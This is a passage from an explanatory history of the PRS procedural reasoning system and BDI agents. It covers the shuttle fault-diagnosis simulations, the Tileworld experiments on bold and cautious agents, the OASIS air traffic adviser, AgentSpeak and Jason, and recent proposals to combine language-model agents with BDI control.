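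The same caution applies to the claim that PRS "met every criterion" that Laffey and colleagues had published in 1988 for real-time reasoning systems. Those criteria included interrupt handling, continuous operation, coping with noisy data and shifting the focus of attention. Most of these are abilities, and the developers judged for themselves whether PRS had them. In the same conclusion, Georgeff and Ingrand wrote that "a number of critical research problems" remained before PRS would be reliable enough for actual space operations. Both statements can be true, since a program can have a mechanism for handling interrupts and still fail too often to be trusted on a spacecraft. A later paper on PRS, *An architecture for real-time reasoning and system control*, made the milder claim that it met "many of the critical requirements" for such systems.

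Georgeff and Ingrand planned to cover all the malfunction procedures and flight rules for the thrusters, and then to test PRS against the main shuttle simulators at NASA's Johnson Space Center. Hiers (1990), in *Reaction control system/remote manipulator system automation*, described a related project at Johnson to encode the malfunction procedures for the shuttle's robot arm in PRS, connect the result to a high-fidelity simulator and run it through various faults. NASA was thus still evaluating PRS in 1990, partly for possible use on the planned Space Station Freedom.

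Some later accounts state that PRS monitored the thrusters of the shuttle Discovery, but no primary source has been found to confirm this. Georgeff and Ingrand's papers describe only simulated faults, and Hiers's project also used a simulator.

### Bold and cautious agents

The shuttle papers did not settle how much time PRS should spend reconsidering its plans. Georgeff and Ingrand pointed out in 1989 that this time depends on the invocation conditions of the metalevel KAs. PRS is cautious and chooses each action carefully if those KAs run often, but is bold and acts quickly on the choices it has already made if they rarely run. Georgeff and Ingrand did not report running the shuttle application both ways.

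*Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) describes a simulated robot on a grid that pushes tiles into holes and avoids obstacles while objects appear and disappear. Experimenters can adjust both the world and the agent, which made it practical to compare agents under different conditions. Pollack and Ringuette expected the best strategy for controlling an agent's reasoning to depend largely on its environment.

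Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, tested this with a simplified version. They removed the tiles, so an agent scored by reaching a hole. Their agents automatically had perfect knowledge of the grid's current state but could not foresee changes. Each agent planned a complete path to one hole at a time.

Kinny and Georgeff varied how long an agent took to make a plan, how fast the world changed, and the agent's commitment, meaning how much of a plan it carried out before planning again. A bold agent finished its plan before making a new one, while a cautious agent replanned after every step. Each data point was the average of five games.

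Suppose a hole is ten steps away, each step takes one unit of time, and making a plan takes two. A bold agent plans once and reaches the hole after 12 units. A cautious agent plans before every step and needs 30, so it misses the hole if the hole lasts for only 20. If planning takes no time, both agents need ten units, but the cautious one can adapt sooner. If the hole vanishes after three steps, the cautious agent can turn towards another one immediately, while the bold agent walks seven more steps to an empty square.

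Bold agents did better than cautious ones when planning was slow. When planning was quick, cautious agents caught up in fast-changing worlds, where an old plan was more likely to be useless.

Kinny and Georgeff also tested agents that kept to a plan unless a particular kind of change occurred. Bold agents that replanned when their target disappeared beat more cautious agents at every rate of change in that comparison. This makes sense, because such an agent makes a new plan only when the old one has become worthless.

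That result supports Rao and Georgeff's argument that an agent should reconsider only sometimes. It also relies on the same assumption, that the agent can recognize an important change instantly. In this version of Tileworld, an agent learned immediately, without having to check, that its target had gone. Flakey would have needed a sensor reading and a KA to interpret it, and on the shuttle even an apparently simple pressure reading took several seconds to check.

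### Georgeff's later account

Georgeff retold the experiment in the 1999 panel paper he wrote with colleagues, using a graph of bold and cautious agents. The cautious agent replans at every change, as Georgeff thought classical decision theory required. The bold agent replans only at "crucial" times. The graph omits conventional software, which never reconsiders its plans. According to Georgeff, such software does better than the cautious agent when the world changes slowly, but quickly becomes worse as the changes speed up.

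"Bold" meant something different in 1999 than it had in 1991. In the basic comparison of 1991, the bold agent finished its plan before reconsidering, much like Georgeff's conventional software. The bold agent of 1999 resembles the 1991 agent that also replanned when its target vanished. A reader who combines the two accounts could easily credit persistence alone for success that also depended on that replanning.

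The 1999 version also leaves out planning time. In 1991 the cautious agents caught up with the bold ones in fast-changing worlds when planning was quick, but the bold agents did better when planning was slow. The statement that software quickly falls behind if it never reconsiders its plans is therefore too general. Georgeff's broader conclusion, that an agent should commit to its plans but reconsider them at appropriate moments, fits the 1991 results well.

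### Pollack's replication

In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the test in a richer world. In the original Tileworld, every task was to fill a hole, and the score did not depend on the method, so an agent had little to deliberate about. Pollack's group added a fuel supply that agents had to maintain and a second kind of task, building stockpiles of tiles. They also gave shapes to the tiles and holes. Any tile could fill a hole, but a matching one earned more points. An agent could carry several tiles at once, but this burned fuel faster.

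Pollack also used a form of commitment closer to IRMA's compatibility filter. The most committed agent seldom reconsidered before completing its plan, while the least committed always stopped to weigh the changes it perceived. The experiment crossed 14 levels of commitment with 11 rates of change, with 51 trials for each of the 154 combinations. Each trial lasted 80,000 clock ticks, where a tick is the time the agent takes to move one unit of distance. Preliminary tests had determined the number and length of trials needed for stable averages.

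More committed agents tended to do better, although the plotted lines for individual commitment levels sometimes crossed. Raising commitment above a certain level did not help, and lowering it below another did no further harm.

The table compares the most and least committed agents. The t value is the difference between their average scores divided by the uncertainty in that difference, so a large value is hard to attribute to chance.

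| Rate of change | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 | 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| t value | 1.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 4.1 | 5.7 | 6.7 | 7.0 | 4.9 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 0.7 |

The difference was statistically significant at all but the slowest and fastest rates. In the slowest world, scores varied greatly from trial to trial because an agent sometimes had the chance to complete every task. In the fastest, both agents failed at nearly everything, so their scores could not differ much.

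The advantage also rose with the rate of change, peaked and then fell. Pollack called the difference "not enormous". In the graphs, it was roughly 0.1 at its peak, on a measure that reached about 0.65 in slow worlds.

Pollack explained the rise and fall by two opposing effects of filtering. In a slow world, few options arise and the agent has plenty of time to consider them, so filtering saves little. As the world speeds up, options multiply and time becomes scarcer, which makes filtering more valuable. But the agent also completes a smaller share of its tasks, and each opportunity it wrongly filters out matters more. Eventually the losses from missed opportunities offset the benefit of saving time. The explanation is plausible, though the experiment measured only the combined effect.

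This worthwhile replication used about ten times as many trials per condition as Kinny and Georgeff had, gave the agents more to think about, and still found that commitment helped. However, Pollack had helped design IRMA and Georgeff had helped design PRS, so neither study came from a disinterested party. Both studies also compared different amounts of commitment within the same general approach, so neither could show how far the best of these agents fell short of the best possible performance.

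### A comparison with decision theory

In *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent*, Simari and Parsons addressed that gap by comparing two agents in the simplified Tileworld without tiles. One was a BDI agent, and the other was based on a Markov decision process, a mathematical model from which a program can calculate the best action for every possible state in advance. During the run, the second agent only has to look up the action for its current state.

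The difficulty is the number of states. On a grid of n by n squares, the agent can be in any of n² places, and each square may or may not contain a hole, which gives

n² × 2^(n²) states.

A 4×4 grid has 1,048,576 states and a 7×7 grid has about 10¹⁶, far too many for an exact solution. Simari and Parsons therefore used approximations. In one, the agent considered only the nearest few holes. In another, they combined four overlapping 4×4 solutions into a 7×7 window that moved with the agent.

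On the 7×7 grid, the best approximation, which considered the three nearest holes, beat the BDI agent even when the BDI agent could replan without losing any time. On a 20×20 grid, the BDI agent performed much better when the world changed slowly and at least as well at every other speed. Simari and Parsons did 20 runs at each rate of change and described their work as preliminary.

The small-grid result counts against Georgeff's view that decision theory means constant, computationally heavy replanning. The decision-theoretic agent chooses a new action at every step, which makes it as cautious as an agent can be, but it did its heavy calculations before the run began. Commitment saves time that an agent would otherwise spend deliberating while the world changes, so it saves much less if a designer can do that work beforehand.

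The result on the large grid is harder to interpret because the BDI agent could see all 400 squares, while the moving-window agent saw only three squares in each direction. The moving-window agent's defeat shows that its approximation scaled badly, which is a practical advantage for the BDI approach, but the comparison does not isolate the value of keeping intentions.

Simari and Parsons also credited Kinny and Georgeff with showing that performance depends on how much information an agent has and how reliably its actions work. The 1991 experiment varied neither, and its agents had perfect information. Those findings probably come from later work by Martijn Schut and Michael Wooldridge, whose BDI agent Simari and Parsons used.

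### From the grid to PRS

Pollack deliberately made Tileworld artificial, giving up realism for control, and concluded only that filtering works "at least within the Tileworld". But *Specification of a test environment and performance measures for perturbation-tolerant cognitive agents* argues that Tileworld, though perhaps the most adjustable of the standard test worlds, still has few features that an experimenter can easily isolate and measure.

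The simplified agents also lack most of what distinguishes PRS. They make a complete plan for one hole, whereas PRS acts on partial plans and fills in the details later. They have no library of procedures written by specialists, and they never have to coordinate several intentions the way INTERFACE did when it checked a sensor before answering a request.

For the same reason, PRS does not fit neatly on a scale from bold to cautious. By default, it boldly keeps to the route it has chosen for a goal, but it changes tasks readily. When an intention that was waiting for some condition becomes active again, PRS by default runs it immediately and suspends whatever else is running. Tests on an agent that pursues one hole at a time cannot show whether this combination works well.

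The grid experiments support the choice in PRS to stick to a plan by default. This is sensible when deliberation takes time, provided that something reliably detects when the plan is no longer worth following. In PRS, this would usually be a KA written for the purpose. But how often the shuttle's metalevel KAs should have run depends on how quickly faults develop and how long each decision takes, which neither Kinny and Georgeff nor Pollack measured for the shuttle.

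## Reports from use, and the influence on multi-agent systems

Grid experiments could not show how well PRS would work in practical applications. After the shuttle work, many of those applications came from the Australian Artificial Intelligence Institute in Melbourne, which opened in 1988 with Georgeff as its director and SRI among its backers. The institute's staff continued to develop PRS and rewrote it in C++ as dMARS, the distributed Multi-Agent Reasoning System. Before the institute closed in 1999, they applied the two programs to air traffic, air combat, telecommunications and business processes. The main accounts of how well these systems worked call for some caution because the institute's staff wrote them.

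### Landing aircraft at Sydney

OASIS (Optimal Aircraft Sequencing using Intelligent Scheduling) was a prototype adviser for the Flow Director at Sydney airport, the controller who decides the order in which arriving aircraft land. According to Ljungberg and Lucas (1992), in *The OASIS Air Traffic Management System*, the job was hard because Sydney's landing capacity varied, from 60 aircraft an hour in good weather to only 12 with some combinations of runways. The Flow Director also usually had to settle each landing time about 20 minutes before touchdown and then tell pilots to change speed, alter their path or circle.

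OASIS was a multi-agent system, meaning that its agents acted separately and exchanged messages. Every arriving aircraft had its own agent, which predicted the landing time, compared its predictions with the radar data and worked out possible instructions for the pilot. Five more agents handled matters that concerned all the aircraft, such as the wind and the order of landing. One of them, the "sequencer", searched for the landing order with the least delay. If OASIS needed an answer before the search ended, it used the best order found so far and put any remaining aircraft at the end.

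Ljungberg and Lucas work through a case with three similar aircraft, one runway and a minimum of three minutes between landings. The normal descent speed is 300 knots.

| Aircraft | Landing time if left alone | Assigned time | Possible instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 01:01 | 01:00 | speed up to 320 knots |
| N | 01:02 | 01:03 | slow to 280 knots |
| S2 | 01:03 | 01:06 | slow to 260 knots |

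Bringing S1 forward by a minute cuts the total delay from six minutes to four. If N then passes a radio beacon a minute late, its agent cancels the slowdown, and N still lands at 01:03 without affecting the other two. If N were later than that, its agent would have to request a new time from the sequencer, and S2 would have to move as well.

Rao and Georgeff described the sequencer as single-minded. It kept its schedule until it believed that all the aircraft had landed in the planned order, or no longer believed that the next one could land on time. A change in the wind did not make it reschedule if every aircraft could still land as planned. Taken literally, this rule is too rigid, because the sequencer would also ignore a runway change that left the next aircraft on time. According to the institute's product description, *OASIS (Optimal Aircraft Sequencing using Intelligent Scheduling)*,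 the system could recalculate quickly after a runway change and fit in unexpected arrivals. The working sequencer therefore probably reconsidered its schedule in more situations than the two in the theory.

In 1992 OASIS ran only on simulated traffic, including a peak-hour sample of 65 arrivals in three and a half hours. By 1995 Rao and Georgeff reported that up to 70 or 80 agents ran at once and that OASIS had received live radar data in trials at Sydney, in parallel with normal operations. According to the product description, the prototype "successfully completed operational tests" in April 1995. None of these accounts states how much delay OASIS saved or how often Flow Directors agreed with its advice.

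Ljungberg and Lucas compared OASIS with its rivals by features alone. COMPAS at Frankfurt and MAESTRO at Orly, near Paris, were conventional programs that planned for a single runway, and COMPAS did not monitor aircraft after setting their order. OASIS was more ambitious, but controllers were already using both rivals, so an airport could get useful help with sequencing without BDI agents.

It is unclear what happened after the trials. The institute was working on a commercial version called HORIZON, which it expected to release in late 1997, but there seems to be no public record of an airport installing it. Airservices Australia's *FOI 04 25 26 Documents for release* (2025) mentions a tool called Maestro in connection with arrivals at Melbourne. Airservices Australia succeeded the authority that sponsored OASIS, and its Maestro probably descends from the French system.

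### Air combat and telecommunications

In one air combat simulation, rules written in FORTRAN had represented the pilots' reasoning, and a change of tactics took two months to implement. Rao and Georgeff of the institute reported that after the team replaced the rules with plans, the same kind of change took less than a day. They credited the plan language, which let users express what they knew in terms of beliefs, goals and intentions without learning low-level programming.

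An improvement of that size is probably real, but the figure is the developers' own before-and-after comparison, and they did not say how many changes they had timed or how large these were. Rewriting the software from scratch in any language that kept the tactics separate from the rest of the simulation might have produced part of the improvement. The figure also measures only how quickly people could change the tactics, not whether the simulated pilots flew any better.

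There is less evidence from telecommunications. Rao and Georgeff listed network management among their large applications without giving a result. The institute also used dMARS to build a system for customer service staff at the telephone company Optus. The target was to deal with 98 percent of enquiries in a single contact.

### AgentSpeak and its relatives

The reputation of these systems grew faster than the evidence for them. In 1999, the introduction to the panel paper by Georgeff and colleagues referred to "the now-famous fault diagnosis system for the space shuttle", although the published tests had all used simulators. It also described BDI as possibly the best known and best studied model of practical reasoning among agent researchers.

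Much of the later influence came through AgentSpeak(L), the small language that Rao published in 1996. It has the main ingredients of PRS in a form that fits on a page. Ljungberg and Lucas had printed one of OASIS's PRS plans, which checks whether an aircraft has reached a checkpoint on time. In AgentSpeak it would look roughly like this:

```
+arrived(Checkpoint, Time)
   : expected(Checkpoint, Est) & threshold(Limit) & Time - Est > Limit
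   <- !construct_new_plan(Time - Est).
```

The first line is the trigger, and its plus sign marks a new belief. The part after the colon is the context, which must be true according to the agent's beliefs before the agent can use the plan. The body follows the arrow, and here it posts one subgoal, marked with an exclamation mark as in PRS. If the aircraft is on time, the plan does not apply. The original PRS version put the comparison with the limit in the body, as two branches of the graph.

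AgentSpeak was at first an abstract language. Jason, an interpreter written in Java, made it practical. *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* (2025) points out that Jason also added a way to update beliefs from what the agent perceives. Former staff of the Australian institute founded the company Agent Oriented Software and developed JACK, the PRS descendant on which Winikoff and Cranefield later checked their path counts. SRI maintained its own Lisp version of PRS, PRS-CL, and then built a successor, SPARK.

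Researchers still use and extend these languages. *Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation* (2026) describes AgentSpeak(L) as one of the most widely adopted BDI architectures and uses "BDI agent" and "AgentSpeak(L) agent" interchangeably. *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents* (2026) proposes a new kind of plan that contains both the steps towards a goal and the reactions that belong with them. Its developers added it to the agent languages Jason and ASTRA and found it more efficient than the traditional form in at least some applications. This is good evidence that PRS shaped how people write agents, but it doesn't establish how well those agents perform.

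### Learning and other agents

The 1998 panel behind the 1999 paper also had to answer the objections that the basic BDI model seemed unsuitable for systems that must learn and that its architecture did not explicitly provide for dealing with other agents. Newer designs such as InteRRaP and TouringMachines did provide for other agents.

Pollack replied in defense of IRMA and Bratman's Claim that agents tend to bypass options that conflict with their intentions. She argued that the claim concerns one part of practical reasoning, so it has to be compatible with some theory of learning and some theory of social interaction but doesn't have to supply either. She saw no evidence that IRMA agents were inherently bad at learning or cooperating, and mentioned early work with Eithan Ephrati and Sigalit Ur that used commitment to intentions to increase cooperation.

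This is a fair defence of the claim, but it is less useful to somebody choosing software. PRS agents could exchange messages, as the two copies in the shuttle application did, but the interpreter could not represent a plan shared by several agents or improve its procedures with experience. The programmer had to add both abilities.

Milind Tambe, another member of the panel, compared BDI with Soar, an architecture that grew out of cognitive psychology. Soar selects "operators", which resemble reactive plans, and Tambe found the two approaches fully compatible at an abstract level:

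| BDI | Soar |
|---|---|
| beliefs | part of the current state |
| desires | goals, including subgoals |
| intentions | selected operators |
| commitment strategy | conditions for ending an operator |

Soar had a form of learning called "chunking" and a mechanism for keeping the agent's state consistent, both of which BDI systems apparently lacked. It had also been applied to air-combat simulation, so the institute's success there does not show that the job needed a BDI design. Tambe's own STEAM system for teamwork ran on Soar but drew on BDI research by Cohen, Levesque and others about intentions that agents hold jointly. Tambe worried that the two communities knew too little of each other and might reinvent each other's work.

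Researchers have since studied learning in BDI agents extensively. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025) surveys 98 papers and sorts them by the part of the BDI cycle that machine learning took over. In 81 of them, machine learning handled belief representation, planning, or both. Only seven dealt with belief revision, which restores consistency when new information contradicts old, and most of those seven did not really resolve conflicts. Agiollo and Omicini suggest that researchers have avoided the steps that require verification because neural networks are hard to inspect or correct.

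One of the seven is a simple but useful combination. Sara Montagna and colleagues connected a Jason agent to a decision tree, a model that learns a sequence of yes-or-no tests from data. The agent received the tree's suggestions as beliefs, then decided whether to follow them or rely on knowledge that experts had written down.

The survey probably overstates how many people are working on BDI itself. Agiollo and Omicini included systems they could map onto the architecture, even ones that never mention beliefs or intentions. Half of the 98 papers used large language models, the text-generating programs behind modern chatbots, and many language-model agents were included on this basis. Only 38 papers came with public code, and 31 of those concerned agents built on language models.

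### Language models that draft plans

Botti (2025) raises a worry like Tambe's about reinvention, arguing in *Agentic AI and Multiagentic* that "agentic AI" is mostly a new name for intelligent agents, and that developers who don't know the older research will repeat its mistakes. A language model that divides a goal into subtasks, calls tools and checks its progress faces familiar problems of planning, memory and coordination. Botti also accepts that a language model's ability to respond to an arbitrary instruction is a major advance over a BDI agent limited to a fixed library of plans.

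In *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, Nowaczyk (2025) proposes letting a language model suggest beliefs and draft plans while keeping the rest of the BDI machinery. Explicit rules determine when the agent adopts a plan, how long it stays committed, and what makes it reconsider. In Nowaczyk's example, a vehicle's battery overheats. A model drafts a diagnosis and a series of steps, and other components check them against known hazards and try them in simulation. If the predicted risk is high enough, the system limits the vehicle's power with a reversible command. If any check fails, it stops and calls a person. *From Prompt-Response to Goal-Directed Systems* (2026) similarly separates the language model from control flow, memory and tool use.

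These are designs, and the experiments of 2026 test only parts of them. *Prefix Executability* (2026), which comes closest to Nowaczyk's proposal, compares ReAct, a common method in which a model alternates between reasoning and acting, with a "Dual-Loop" agent that follows a plan and verifies actions before executing them. Each agent attempted 200 tasks from each of two collections of tool-use problems. On a measure of how reliably the intermediate steps could be executed, Dual-Loop scored 0.94 on both collections, while ReAct scored 0.47 and 0.48. But ReAct had the highest or joint highest rate of final success on both, at 0.94 and 0.69. The checks made the steps much more reliable without getting more tasks done. That may not be worthwhile for booking a restaurant, but it would be very worthwhile on a spacecraft, where a wrong valve command can do harm before anyone corrects it.

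*Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (2026) tested beliefs separately, leaving the language model unchanged and varying only the information available to it. Agents that could query an explicit record of the current state and simulate the effect of an action did better and worked more efficiently than the same agents without this help.

Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, studied how far a model should plan ahead when it cannot see everything. "Conservative" agents planned only with facts they had been told or had observed. "Aggressive" agents guessed the missing facts and planned all the way to the goal. On 100 navigation problems and 100 household tasks, the two kinds of agent generally solved similar numbers of problems. The conservative agents usually made fewer failed attempts but needed more calls to the model.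 In the navigation problems, aggressive agents given statistical hints about the layout used about 40 percent fewer calls than the conservative agents, which received no hints.

The result only loosely resembles the one for Tileworld's bold and cautious agents, because nothing in these worlds changed unless the agent acted. The danger was therefore a wrong guess rather than an outdated plan. The conservative agents are closer to PRS, which also acts on partial plans.

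The most discouraging finding is that LLM-based agents rarely recognized when to give up. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu, Miró López-Feliu and colleagues, 2026) reports on 1,800 episodes with four models on 50 tasks, ten of which were impossible. A hidden formal model of each task checked every action. When the models had to submit a complete plan, the best combination of model and prompting solved 78 percent of the solvable tasks. When they acted step by step, and one inapplicable action ended the episode, no combination solved more than 40 percent. They recognized the impossible tasks in fewer than 10 percent of episodes. Adding a critic or a reflection memory to ReAct did not help.

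A single-minded agent that relied on one of these models to judge whether success was still possible would often persist with a hopeless task. The best models of late 2026 may well achieve higher rates, since the four models included Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which is small and fairly old. None of these experiments tested the full proposal by comparing a language model controlled by a BDI interpreter with the model alone.

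The two kinds of agent also differ in ways that matter for safety. Georgeff and Lansky argued that PRS could be trusted partly because people validated every KA before the program ran. A plan that a language model has just written has had no such check, and rules for adopting plans can reject only the faults that someone thought to test for. PRS can also delete a false belief from its database, whereas some of a language model's beliefs are spread across its parameters, where no one can simply delete them.

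Speed is another difference. *Contemporary Agent Technology* (2025) considers BDI a useful way to structure language-model agents and cites ChatBDI, which combines a language model with Jason. It also warns that slow model responses could be a problem in real time. PRS's guarantee of noticing events depends on matching them faster than they arrive. If matching took a two-second call to a model, one event every two seconds would be enough to break the guarantee. A designer could preserve it by leaving the matching to PRS and making the call a separate task that waits in the background, much as the shuttle's valve checks did.

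Such a design would be most useful for problems the library doesn't cover, such as the shuttle faults that no written procedure fitted. A language model could at least propose a test for these faults, but the flight controllers would then have to judge an unfamiliar procedure while the fault was still developing.
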